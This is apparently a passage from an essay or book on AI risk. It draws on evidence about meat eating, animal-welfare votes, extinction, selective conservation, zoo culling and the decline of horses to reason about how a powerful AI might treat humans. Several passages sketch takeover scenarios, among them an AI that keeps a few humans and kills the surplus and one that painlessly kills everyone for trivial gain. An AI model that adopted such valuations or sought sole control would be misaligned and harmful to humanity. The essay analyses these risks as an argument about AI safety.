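The results have held up fairly well. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with larger samples and judged the replication successful. They did not repeat the third, which most directly tests the idea that people deny that animals have minds to feel better about what they are about to eat.

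Seeing an animal as food can reduce people's concern for it even if they don't eat it themselves. Bratanova and her co-authors (2011) told participants about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea. Those who learned that local people regard it as food thought it less capable of suffering and less deserving of concern. It made no difference whether they also read that local people hunt it or that they only eat animals already dead. *Why people eat animals*, a book chapter on the psychology of meat, describes research in which people found the same meat less appetising when they believed it came from a baby animal.

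The decision rule set out earlier assumes that the stronger party's estimate of the weaker being's loss is independent of its own gain. These experiments indicate that people who stand to gain from an animal's death tend to believe that the animal has less to lose. A small weight therefore protects animals even less than the rule predicts, and it gives the least protection to those most useful to eat.

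### Votes and purchases

Agricultural economists call a related puzzle the "vote-buy gap". *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* (2019), by Bailey Norwood, Glynn Tonsor and Jayson Lusk, studies people who support rules such as limits on battery cages but do not buy the products that meet them. In 2008 about 63% of California's voters backed a measure against battery cages, at a time when fewer than one in ten eggs sold in the United States came from cage-free hens. Many of these voters must have been buying eggs from caged hens, although they were free to buy cage-free eggs.

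Several places have since voted on farm animals, or come close to it.

| Measure | What it would require | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, Question 3 (2016) | Room for hens, veal calves and breeding pigs to lie down, stand up and turn around, including on farms elsewhere that sell in the state | 78% in favour |
| California, Proposition 12 (2018) | Similar, with at least 24 square feet for each breeding pig | 63% in favour |
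| Switzerland, factory farming initiative (2022) | Organic-level standards for all livestock within 25 years, and for imports | 63% against |
| Oregon, Initiative Petition 28 (2026) | An end to nearly all killing and harming of animals | Too few signatures for a vote |

The two American laws require little. Under the usual system, a pregnant sow lives in a crate about 2 by 7 feet, too small for her to turn around in. The laws require enough room for her to turn around, but farmers can still slaughter her and her piglets. Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that campaigns for the laws, reports that over 45% of US pork production already comes from farms without such crates. Moynihan's *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’* (2026) reports that Joe Maxwell, a hog farmer and former lieutenant governor of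 Missouri, gets about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California than for others. California also raises very few pigs, so its voters were mostly regulating farmers in other states.

Both laws were still in force in early December 2026. The Supreme Court upheld Proposition 12 in 2023 against a challenge by the National Pork Producers Council. *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives* (Millstein, 2026) describes how it then survived attacks from Congress, the Trump administration and the pork industry. On 13 July 2026 a federal court in California dismissed most of a further challenge by the meat company Triumph Foods. *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling* (Neeley, 2026) explains that the surviving claim concerns an exception for sales at federally inspected slaughterhouses in California. Triumph argues that this favours companies with plants in the state. A court had already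 struck down the same exception in the Massachusetts law while leaving the rest in place, so Triumph could win on this point without overturning the rules on sow crates.

Congress is the greater threat. The farm bill that the House of Representatives passed in April contains a provision called Save Our Bacon, which would stop states from applying their housing rules to pork from elsewhere. AG Information Network of the West's *Senate committee rejects Prop 12 farm bill language* (2026) reported that the Senate's agriculture committee rejected the provision 11 to 10 in August, and the committee's September bill leaves it out. The House committee's chair still insists on some version of it. Other House Republicans have warned that this could stop the whole bill from passing, according to SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026). Democrats take control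 of both chambers in January, so Republicans have only until then to pass the provision.

Swiss voters had a more demanding choice. The initiative they voted on in September 2022 would have held every farm to at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the country's main organic label, and kept out imports that fell short. Organic food made up only about a tenth of what the Swiss bought, so the initiative would have changed nearly everyone's shopping and most farmers' work. Nearly two-thirds of voters rejected it, and the only canton to accept it was Basel-Stadt, a city with hardly any farms. The result does not mean that the Swiss care less about animals than Californians do, since some voters may have thought the existing rules sufficient. Those rules were already some of the strictest in the world and included a limit of 1,500 fattening pigs or 18,000 laying hens per farm.

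The Oregon petition went much further, with exceptions only for self-defence and veterinary care, though it did not apply to insects. Shumway (2026), in *Oregon's IP 28 won't be on November ballots*, reported that the petition's backers submitted 142,784 signatures, of which officials judged 104,262 valid, about 11% fewer than they needed. Leaders of both parties opposed it, as did farmers, fishers and Native American tribes with treaty rights to hunt. The breadth of this opposition is better evidence of how a vote would have gone than the shortage of signatures, which means little because none of the other 88 initiatives proposed in Oregon that year gathered enough either.

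Across these cases, people supported protection when it required little of them and stopped when it would have changed how they ate. Four campaigns in different places can't establish how large a burden it takes for support to collapse, and Californians were voting mainly on other people's farms while the Swiss were voting on their own. Still, support fell in the order one would expect from people who give animals' interests a small weight.

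### Cruelty laws that exempt farms

Laws against cruelty have a similar limit. Every US state makes cruelty to animals a crime, but most exempt farming practices that are "customary", "accepted" or "normal". Farmers routinely castrate piglets without anaesthetic, though a person who did this to a puppy at home could be prosecuted. The lawyer David Wolfson pointed out in *Beyond the Law* (1996) that such exemptions let the industry decide what counts as cruel. A practice becomes legal once enough farmers adopt it, however painful it is.

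Federal law has similar gaps. The Animal Welfare Act of 1966, which regulates laboratories, dealers and zoos, excludes animals raised for food. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make animals insensible to pain before killing them, but the Department of Agriculture does not apply it to poultry, and chickens alone are more than nine in ten of the land animals killed for food in the United States.

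Many other countries forbid "unnecessary" suffering, but their courts and officials have usually accepted suffering as necessary if it is part of an efficient way to produce food. Even slight concern for animals is enough to condemn someone who beats a horse in anger, because he gains almost nothing by it. But crates and tail-cutting save an industry money, and the law has usually allowed them. Farm lobbies are partly responsible, as they have more at stake in these rules than any voter does. Where citizens can legislate directly, as in Massachusetts and California, they have gone a little further than their representatives were willing to go.

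### Ignorance, low concern or a collective-action problem

Perhaps people would treat animals much better if they knew what happens on farms. Some people are certainly misinformed. In the 2017 survey of US adults, 75% said they usually buy products from animals treated humanely, which is impossible if 99% of livestock live on factory farms and such farms are as bad as critics believe. If ignorance is the main cause of the gap, informing people should change what they buy.

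Argument and information do somewhat change how much meat people buy. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity, and then examined receipts from the campus restaurants. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases that contained it fell from 52% to 45%. Among the others, it stayed at 52%. This is good evidence because it measures what students bought instead of what they said. But even the students who had just considered the case against factory farming kept buying most of the meat they had bought before.

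Some ignorance is also deliberate. When Bell, Norwood and Lusk let people choose between seeing how farmers house pregnant sows and looking at a blank screen, about a third chose the blank screen. They suspected enough not to want to know more. The experiments on mind denial are also consistent with deliberate ignorance. Farmers know the most about how farmed animals are treated, and most of them eat meat.

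A powerful AI would probably know very well what its actions did to humans. This knowledge would give humans only limited protection if the AI cared about them as much as people care about animals, because removing people's ignorance would only modestly reduce the harm they do to animals. An AI could also have false beliefs about how much humans can suffer. People shape such beliefs about animals to suit their plans, but the research on meat eaters doesn't show whether an AI would do the same.

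The collective-action explanation is more flattering to humans. A shopper may think that leaving a chicken on the shelf makes no difference to any chicken, because the shop will order as many as before. She might gladly give up cheap chicken if everyone else did, so she votes to ban it but still buys it. Economists have found this gap between voting and buying, and the collective-action explanation predicts it more directly than ignorance or low concern does.

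Her belief about the shop is mistaken on average. Suppose the shop orders chickens in crates of 25, and orders one crate fewer whenever sales fall by 25. Most customers who skip a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 causes the shop to order 25 fewer. On average, then, skipping one chicken reduces the order by one chicken (1/25 × 25). Some philosophers reply that waste and slack in the supply chain make a single purchase much less likely to matter than this suggests. Lower demand also lowers the price, which leads others to buy more. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), Norwood and Lusk allowed for the price effect and estimated that giving up one egg reduces production by about 0.9 of an egg. People may still act on the mistaken belief, and that is what matters for explaining their behaviour.

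A yes vote can come from very little concern for the animals, so it does not show that a single agent with power over all the farms would follow the voter's preference and not the shopper's, even though that agent's decision would plainly make a difference. Suppose that better housing for sows would add $10 a year to the pork bill of each of a state's 10 million households, and that the sows behind each household's pork now suffer a loss equal to $100. A household that gives this loss a weight of 0.01 values sparing the sows behind its own pork at $1, so it will not pay $10 in the shop. In a vote, it still risks only $10, but the rule would spare the sows of all 10 million households, which it values at $10 million at the same weight. It should vote yes, even if its weight were 100,000 times smaller.

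Suppose one owner with the same weight of 0.01 controls all the farms and receives all the pork. Better housing would cost him $100 million a year, and he values sparing the sows at $10 million, so he keeps the crates. The household voted for better housing only because other households would pay nearly all the cost. It would have voted no if it had cared about their bills as much as its own. A single powerful agent pays the whole cost itself, so its choice resembles that of a shopper who understands that her purchase matters.

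If real voters reasoned exactly like this household, the Swiss initiative would have passed easily, since each voter could have improved the lives of millions of animals for a somewhat higher food bill. The Swiss may have minded the costs to farmers and poorer shoppers, or their concern may not have grown with the number of animals. A single vote also almost never decides the result, so people can vote out of sympathy for pigs with practically no effect on their own food bills. And some people, out of fairness, are willing to pay their share only if everyone else does. Their votes measure their concern better than their purchases do, and an agent like them that ruled alone would treat animals better than the market does.

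That improvement is limited, because most of the harm remains even when voting removes the collective-action problem. Voters in California could have demanded much more than room for a sow to turn around, and Swiss voters rejected stronger protections. A collective-action problem helps explain why people wait for a law before they stop buying from the worst farms, but not why the law doesn't go further. Low concern for animals explains that, and also why informed students still bought most of their usual meat and why legislators exempt standard practices. It is the best single explanation of the three, though low concern may itself partly reflect habit and the wish to think well of oneself.

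Central planning did not spare animals from factory farming. In the 1960s and 1970s, officials in the Soviet Union and East Germany controlled nearly all farming and had no competitors to undercut them, yet they built enormous indoor pig and poultry complexes much like those in the West. The comparison is loose, because they were trying to supply scarce meat and may have cared less about animals than Western shoppers did.

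Competition can keep people from acting on their concern for animals. A farmer who wants to give his hens more room may go bankrupt if his competitors do not do the same. A single AI that took over would not face this pressure, but many competing AI systems might, since any system that set aside land or energy for humans could be outcompeted by those that did not. Human welfare would then depend on whether the systems could agree on a rule to protect humans and enforce it, as Californians did for sows.

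## Habitat loss, extinction and selective conservation

Farmers confine pigs on purpose, but people who harm wild animals are mostly trying to do something else, such as grow soybeans or build a port, where the animals happen to live. One species of small snail lived only in Lake Pețea, a Romanian lake fed by warm springs. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake dried up almost completely in 2014. Attempts to breed captured snails failed, and the last one died in June 2016, according to Artensterben's *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*. The snail died out as a side effect of water use, not because anyone was hostile to it. An AI with no use for human bodies or labour could still harm humans in the same way.

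### What drives the losses

The 2019 *Global Assessment* by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, found that changes in land and sea use had done the most harm to nature since 1970, followed by direct exploitation (hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. On land, the main change is the spread of farming. In the sea, fishing does the most damage. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry et al., 2022), which drew on studies that had compared several causes directly, also ranked land and sea use first and exploitation second, but put pollution third.

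Invasive species rank low among the causes of recent declines but high among the causes of extinctions. A 2023 IPBES assessment found that they had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions, mostly on islands where ships had brought rats, cats and other non-native species. Australia has lost more than 40 mammal species since Europeans settled there, and introduced cats and foxes are among the main causes.

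Hunters and fishers usually want the animal itself, while nearly all the other causes harm animals as a side effect. But people can know about a side effect without intending it. Most of the people whose fuel use warms Antarctica like penguins, yet IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026), a press release from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, reports a projection that the number of emperor penguins will halve by the 2080s as the sea ice changes.

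Farming links habitat loss to the treatment of livestock. Livestock production takes up over a quarter of the world's land, according to the review *Livestock–wildlife interactions*. *Destructive by nature?*, an article on human-driven extinctions, cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's land was wild in 1700 and only a quarter in 2000.

### How much humans have destroyed

The IUCN's Red List is the standard inventory of species at risk. On 3 December 2026 it covered 180,090 species, and 50,633 of them (28%) were threatened with extinction, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). The share for all species could be higher or lower, because assessors have covered almost all birds and mammals but very few insects. IPBES allowed for these gaps and estimated that about a million species are threatened, roughly half of them insects.

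Far fewer species are on record as extinct. Artensterben's *IUCN Red List 2025* (2025) gives 935 as of October 2025, and the IUCN added 15 animals in July 2026, most of which had disappeared decades earlier. Extinct species make up about half a per cent of the list. The count is certainly too low, because some species vanish before anyone describes them. Zoologists named the little bettong, an Australian marsupial, in 2025, and the IUCN declared it extinct a year later. The first worldwide assessment of freshwater snails and mussels found that 2.2% were already extinct, compared with 0.4% of other freshwater animals.

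Losses look much larger by weight. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the total weight of the world's mammals at different dates. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), an account from the team's own Weizmann Institute, gives separate figures for sea mammals, which can be subtracted from the totals to get the figures for land mammals.

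| Mammals | 1850s (million tonnes) | Now (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Wild, on land | about 70 | about 20 |
| Wild, in the sea | about 130 | about 40 |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | about 200 | about 1,100 |

Wild mammals have fallen from about half of the total weight of mammals to about a twentieth. In 1850 African elephants alone weighed roughly as much as all wild land mammals do today. The historical figures rest on limited data, and even the present ones are disputed. Santini and colleagues criticised an earlier estimate by the team behind these figures and got much higher numbers by scaling up from local population densities. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues answered that this method produced 55 million tonnes from just 158 species, with about 85% of the weight in ten of them, and implied far more animals than specialists believe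 exist. Even if Santini and colleagues are right, humans and their livestock still greatly outweigh wild mammals.

Roughly two-thirds of the genera of large mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, disappeared between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Researchers still disagree about how much humans were responsible. Those who blame humans point out that the losses came at different times on different continents, often soon after people arrived, and that the same kinds of animals had survived earlier swings between ice ages and warm periods. Those who blame the climate reply that archaeologists have found few sites where people killed these animals, and that in North America many losses coincided with abrupt changes in temperature.

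The shortage of kill sites is weaker evidence against hunting as the cause than it seems, because large animals breed slowly. If a mammoth population could grow by at most 5% a year and hunters killed 7% of it each year, it would shrink by about 2% a year, and a population of 10,000 would fall to about 100 after 230 years. No hunter would have seen much change in a lifetime. The timing of the extinctions makes a large human role likely, at least outside Africa. Climate is unlikely to explain the loss of New Zealand's moas, flightless birds that died out within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival. But people who did not know they were ending a species could not have decided to spare it, so these early losses are better evidence of human power over animals than of how much people cared about them.

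### What people set aside

Conservation is a form of accommodation, which means arranging one's activities, at some sacrifice, so that the weaker party can go on living. Humans do a good deal of conservation. The UN Environment Programme's *Protected Planet Report 2024* counted 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean as protected or conserved, and governments have agreed to reach 30% of each by 2030.

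These percentages overstate how much countries give up by protecting land. In *High and Far* (2009), Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff compared protected land with other land in 147 countries. Protected areas tended to be higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities, where few people would have farmed or built anyway. Many parks also allow fishing, grazing or logging.

The Paulson Institute's *Financing Nature* (2020), probably the most careful estimate of spending on biodiversity conservation, put the 2019 world total at $124 to $143 billion, about 0.15% of world output. Governments spent two to four times as much on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that damage nature.

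Christiano measures kindness by the share of resources spent on weak agents. By that measure, 0.15% is a lot, about 1,500 times the millionth he mentioned. But much of this money protects drinking water, fisheries and holiday destinations, so people would spend it even if they didn't care about animals for their own sake. The spending also hasn't stopped the overall decline, so we can't assume that a given share of resources is enough for safety, because its effect depends on how the rest is spent.

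### The mountain gorilla

Mountain gorillas live in two patches of forest, one in the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and the other at Bwindi in Uganda. The zoologist George Schaller estimated that the Virungas had about 450 gorillas in 1960, and a census in 1981 found about 250. Between those years, Rwanda cleared about two-fifths of its gorilla park for a European-funded scheme to grow pyrethrum, a daisy that yields an insecticide. Poachers killed adults to capture infants for zoos, and gorillas lost hands and feet in snares meant for antelope.

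Rwandan officials then planned to turn more of the park over to cattle. Two American researchers, Amy Vedder and Bill Weber, argued that tourists would bring in more money than cows. In 1979 conservation groups started a project that combined tourism with anti-poaching patrols and teaching in local schools. Guides gradually accustomed some gorilla groups to people. Rangers have followed such groups every day since, and vets treat their wounds and infections in the forest.

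The daily attention seems to be why the gorillas recovered. Robbins and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme conservation leads to recovery of the Virunga mountain gorillas*, used records from 1967 to 2008 to compare groups under this close protection with groups that had only ordinary patrols. The closely protected groups grew by 4.1% a year, while the others shrank by 0.7%. Veterinary care may explain up to 40% of the difference. The Virunga population reached 604 in the census of 2015–16, and a census at Bwindi in 2018 found 459 more. The IUCN moved the mountain gorilla from "critically endangered" to "endangered" in 2018.

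Other people suffered greatly for this. More than 200 rangers have died in the Congolese park, many of them killed by militias. When Uganda made Bwindi a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived by hunting and gathering in the forest, without proper compensation. Rwanda now plans to enlarge its park by about a quarter, which would mean moving thousands of farming households at a cost of well over $200 million.

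Rwanda also earns money from the gorillas, charging each foreign visitor $1,500 for about an hour with them. With eight visitors a day, one gorilla group can bring in up to $4.4 million a year. In the decision rule with a term for usefulness, w × L + v > g, this income raised v from almost nothing to more than cattle or pyrethrum could earn. In the 1960s, when the gorillas had only w to protect them, they lost two-fifths of the park to pyrethrum.

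Still, v was high only because so many foreigners like gorillas, and donors paid for rangers and vets long before tourism was profitable. Rich countries' concern for gorillas thus became a source of income for a poor one. An AI with sole control of everything would have no outsiders to pay it for sparing humans.

Grauer's gorilla, a close relative of the mountain gorilla in eastern Congo, never had a comparable tourist trade. Plumptre and colleagues estimated in 2016 that its numbers had fallen from about 16,900 to 3,800 in twenty years, though later surveys raised the 3,800 estimate to about 6,800. War made protection far harder there, so tourism does not account for the whole difference. Few people outside the region have heard of Grauer's gorilla, though it is at least as similar to humans as the mountain gorilla is.

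### Which species get the money

The economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman studied how the United States chooses which species to help. They suggested a formula for ranking species if the aim is to get the most from a limited budget:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinct the species is from others, U is how much people value it directly, ΔP is how much a project would improve its chance of survival, and C is what the project costs. If $1 million would raise a lizard's chance of survival by 20 percentage points and an eagle's by 2, the lizard should come first unless the eagle is worth more than ten times as much.

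In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), Metrick and Weitzman used regression to separate the influence of several traits on government spending on individual vertebrate species. The traits included body length, type of animal, degree of danger and whether the species had close relatives. Longer animals got more money. Reptiles and amphibians got less than mammals, birds and fish of similar size and status. More endangered species did not get more money and, if anything, got less. About half of all the spending went to ten species, including the bald eagle, the grizzly bear and the Florida panther.

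Big animals need more land, so some of the effect of size may reflect the cost of helping them. That cost cannot explain why the risk of extinction had so little effect. A species that was already fairly safe, such as the bald eagle, should have had a low ΔP and a low priority.

Newer and broader data show much the same pattern. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guénard and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,600 conservation projects worldwide over 25 years. Vertebrates received 83% of the money, and plants and invertebrates less than 7% each. Large mammals make up about a third of threatened mammal species but got 86% of the funding for mammals. Only about 6% of threatened species had any project, while 29% of the money went to species in no particular danger.

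Protecting a favoured species does not reliably protect the others that share its habitat. China has set up dozens of reserves for giant pandas, whose numbers have risen. Li and colleagues (2020) found that leopards had meanwhile disappeared from 81% of the reserves they studied and wolves from 77%.

American law once protected species less selectively than American conservation spending did. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly complete dam in Tennessee because it would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The court ruled that the Endangered Species Act applied whatever the cost. Congress exempted the dam the next year, and the builders finished it. The fish survived because biologists moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere. Congress had passed a law that protected even an obscure fish, then made an exception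 when that protection became expensive, so weaker beings who rely on such a law also need the stronger party to keep supporting it.

In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from this selectiveness against the hope that an AI might preserve humans as people preserve nature. They expect an AI's desires to be too strange to include such a drive, but even a humanlike one would not reassure them. People rally round cute pandas, they write, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog "languish in obscurity until they die out". They conclude that people's other preferences affect what they want to preserve, and that an AI's other desires would affect any similar drive just as much.

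The St Helena earwig, which grew to about eight centimetres and had few admirers, is a fair example of how selective conservation neglects unpopular species. The gastric-brooding frog is a poorer example, because more affection would hardly have saved it. It fascinated biologists by raising its young in its stomach, but the better-known of its two species vanished within about a decade of its discovery, probably because of a fungal disease that nobody identified until the 1990s. The funding data are better evidence than either animal that protection depends on which species people like. If an AI's concern for humans were similarly selective, their protection would depend on which human traits it happened to like, and there is no good way to tell in advance whether it would favour people, as conservationists favour pandas, or neglect them.

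### How often one species ruins another

Some people find hope in the wider range of relations between species, which they argue mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. People protect bees, which pollinate their crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them, and almost nobody thinks about plankton. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys. These people reason that if ruin is rare between species, it should also be unlikely between AI and humans. In their view, greater capability does not change the odds, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction.

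This base-rate objection is right that the powerful seldom set out to exterminate anyone. Humans could probably wipe out most large animals within a few years, but they don't want to. Its proponents accept that indifference can also be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species, but they consider such cases a small minority.

The species that humans have driven extinct are a small share of all species mainly because the total includes so many that humans never meet. Suppose there are 100,000 species, and humans want the land of 1,000 of them and wipe out 300 of those and none of the others. Only 0.3% of all species die out, but a species whose land humans want has a 30% chance of dying out. Someone who knows which group she belongs to should use that group's rate to estimate her own risk.

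*Are we eating the world's megafauna to extinction?* (Ripple et al., 2019) found that 59% of the largest vertebrate species were threatened, compared with 21% of all vertebrates. The largest animals need the most space, breed slowly and carry the most meat. A survey of how humans and living species get along also leaves out the species that are already extinct, such as mammoths and moas.

The odds have also changed as humans became more capable. Our World in Data puts the weight of wild land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. Later estimates are about 70 million tonnes in the 1850s and 20 million now, so each rise in human power went with a further fall. Greater capability gave people new uses for land faster than it gave them reasons to leave it alone. The oldest figures are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead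 to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that many who quote them ignore how uncertain they are. The weight of wild mammals at sea has risen moderately in recent decades, so a decline of this kind need not continue forever.

Avoidance, too, often depends on the weaker side being able to hurt the stronger. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because jellyfish sting. Gelada monkeys and wolves are close enough in strength that a fight would harm both. Weaker beings by definition lack this deterrent, so this kind of avoidance does little to protect them. Mutual benefit is more promising, but it can end when a cheaper substitute appears, as it did for working horses.

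### Plankton or large land animals

The objection would still hold if humans were to AI as plankton are to humans. People don't live where plankton live, want almost nothing that plankton use, and have no hostility toward them, but human activity is still warming and acidifying the water around them.

Humans are more like large land animals than plankton. Their farms cover nearly half of the world's habitable land, and they need fresh water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI would not need crops, but it would need electricity, and solar panels compete with crops for sunlight. It would also need metals and somewhere to release heat. The best sites are often places where humans already live, because those places have roads, ports and power lines. An AI that expanded mostly into deserts or space would conflict with humans much less. Plankton would be the better comparison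 only if the AI could expand beyond the Earth and had little reason to use the Earth as well.

In one respect humans are much safer than the snail of Lake Pețea. They live on every continent and can survive in very different climates, so the loss of a single habitat could not make them extinct. Harm done as a side effect might kill most people and still leave some alive.

Counting extinct species would miss a disaster that killed most members of a species without wiping it out. About 2% of marine mammal species have died out since the 1850s, while the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%, largely because of whaling. The 2% figure suggests that marine mammals have come through fairly well, but the fall in total weight is closer to what happened to the animals. If the number of humans fell by 70%, about 2.5 billion people would remain, and the species would not be close to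 extinction. Species counts are useful for judging whether humanity would survive at all, but the number of individuals matters more to people who want to know their own chances.

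## Survival on the stronger party's terms

Rangers and vets keep mountain gorillas alive, but they also decide which tourists visit a gorilla and when to sedate it with a dart. How partial concern protects a weaker being depends on what the stronger party cares about. People may want a species to continue, individual animals not to suffer, or animals to get what the animals want. They may also enjoy some feature of an animal, such as a pug's face. The size of the loss L in the decision rule depends on which of these people care about, so the same act can be a grave loss by one measure and no loss by another.

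### Zoos and surplus animals

On 29 July 2025 the zoo in Nuremberg, Germany, killed twelve Guinea baboons because it had too many. According to Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management* (2025), the group had grown to 43 in an enclosure meant for 25, and the crowding led to more fights and bite wounds. Since 2011, only two other zoos had taken any of its baboons, a total of 16. Contraceptives had left some females permanently infertile. The zoo did not want to stop breeding, because Guinea baboons are declining in the wild and only 278 live in member zoos of the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA). Staff chose which baboons to kill by age, sex and fitness, and fed some of the meat to the lions and tigers.

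Under the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria's (EAZA) *Position Statement on Management Euthanasia/Culling* (2023), the viability of a population may sometimes take precedence over an individual animal's "right to life". EAZA also considers breeding and rearing young to be good for the parents, so it accepts that zoos may let animals breed and then kill offspring they have no room for. After Copenhagen Zoo killed a healthy young giraffe called Marius in 2014, the BBC's *How many healthy animals do zoos put down?* quoted an estimate from EAZA's director of 3,000 to 5,000 such killings a year in European zoos, counting everything from tadpoles to giraffes. American zoos more often use contraception, but researchers led by the University of Zurich argue that its widespread use is changing the age profile of zoo populations.

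Many people cared about the twelve baboons as individuals. *Ein Jahr nach der Pavian-Tötung in Nürnberg* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) reports that they had filed 800 criminal complaints by July 2026, though there was still no verdict. But someone who cares only about the species has no reason to object to the killing. An AI that cared about humanity in that way might keep a few thousand people, decide which of them had children and kill any it had no room for.

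### Painless killing

EAZA's statement adds that "modern welfare science regards lack of life as a neutral position". Welfare scientists study how animals feel, and a dead animal feels nothing. A farmer can almost completely satisfy a concern for how animals feel by raising pigs outdoors and having them killed at six months without pain or fear, though a pig can live for 15 years or more.

Critics object that the pig loses years of good life. Defenders answer that the pig had no plans for those years, and that the farmer will raise another in its place, which would otherwise never have lived. People do have plans, so this defence would not excuse killing them, but a stronger party that cared only about suffering would disregard those plans. If L includes only suffering, it is zero for a painless death, and no weight w, however large, would prevent the killing. An AI could give human suffering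 as much weight as its own interests and still painlessly kill everyone for a trivial gain.

### Leaving wild animals alone

People mostly respect what wild animals want by leaving them alone, so they don't need to know exactly what the animals want. But an animal would not always choose to be left alone. The philosopher Holmes Rolston described a bison that fell through the ice of the Yellowstone River in 1983. Park officials had ordered people to let it die because they wanted nature to take its course. Some passing snowmobilers ignored the order and tried to pull the bison out with a rope, but failed, and it died that night. The officials' policy protected the park's wildness, but the bison presumably wanted to get out of the water.

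People also tend to stop leaving animals alone once there are too many of them. A 1971 law protects free-roaming horses and burros on federal land in the American West, where herds can double in five years. The government limits their number, and officials remove surplus animals and offer them for adoption. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, reports that about 32,000 roamed there in 2006, some 4,000 over the limit, and that another 26,000 were in government holding facilities. Without removals the herds would overgraze the land and might starve, so the limit may be good for horses in general. But the horses in holding facilities have lost the freedom the law was meant to protect.

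### Dogs bred for their looks

Pug owners are often devoted to their dogs, and pugs have become far more common. The UK Kennel Club registered 2,116 in 2005 and 6,033 in 2020. A pug's flat face, large eyes and wrinkled forehead make it look rather like a baby, which may be why people find it so appealing.

The same flat face makes many pugs ill. O'Neill, Sahota and colleagues (2022), in *Health of Pug dogs in the UK*, compared the veterinary records of 4,308 pugs with those of 21,835 other dogs. In one year, vets diagnosed the airway disorder that comes with a flat face in 6.6% of the pugs and 0.1% of the other dogs. After adjustment for age, sex and several other differences, the pugs had about 54 times the odds of this diagnosis and 13 times the odds of an ulcer on the surface of the eye. Their odds were higher for 23 of 40 common disorders and lower for seven.

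Owners care about their own pugs' health too, and pay vets to treat them. But breeders choose which dogs to breed largely by looks, so as more people come to love the face, more dogs have trouble breathing. A feature that the stronger party enjoys can therefore keep a breed from dying out while making its members worse off, even when people and dogs don't compete for land or food.

### The horse after the motor vehicle

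In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the invention of cars led to the loss of "upwards of 80 percent" of horses from a peak around 1910. The claim can be checked against Kilby's American figures for horses and mules together, which match the census counts for farms.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
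| 1910 | 24.0 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The fall from 1915 to 1960 is 88%. USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives census figures for horses alone, including those in towns, of 23.0 million in 1910 and 21.5 million in 1920, which fits a peak around 1910. Even if every animal in the 1960 figure was a horse, the number of horses had fallen by 87% since 1910. The 1960 figure leaves out pleasure horses kept away from farms, but the fall would be less than 80% only if there were more than 1.5 million of them. The claim is therefore probably right for the United States.

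It is less clear that there was the "massive upsurge in death" that Yudkowsky and Soares also describe. Between 1915 and 1940 the number of horses and mules fell by about 2.5% a year. Horses seldom live much beyond 25 years, so owners could have caused a decline that slow just by breeding fewer foals. Slaughter mattered more later. According to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), the number killed for pet food equalled 6% of the fall in the number on farms in 1940, and an average of about 40% of the yearly fall from 1948 to 1958. In 1952 slaughterhouses killed more than 357,000 horses and mules for pet food, about 6% of those left on farms.

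Most horses disappeared because machines did their work more cheaply. Towns replaced their horses first. The number of horses off farms fell by almost half between 1910 and 1920, while the number on farms barely changed. Csorba cites a 1943 study that found that using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some farm tasks. Some small farms kept horses for light work such as planting, but by 1956 most of the farms that still used them did so for fewer than ten days a year.

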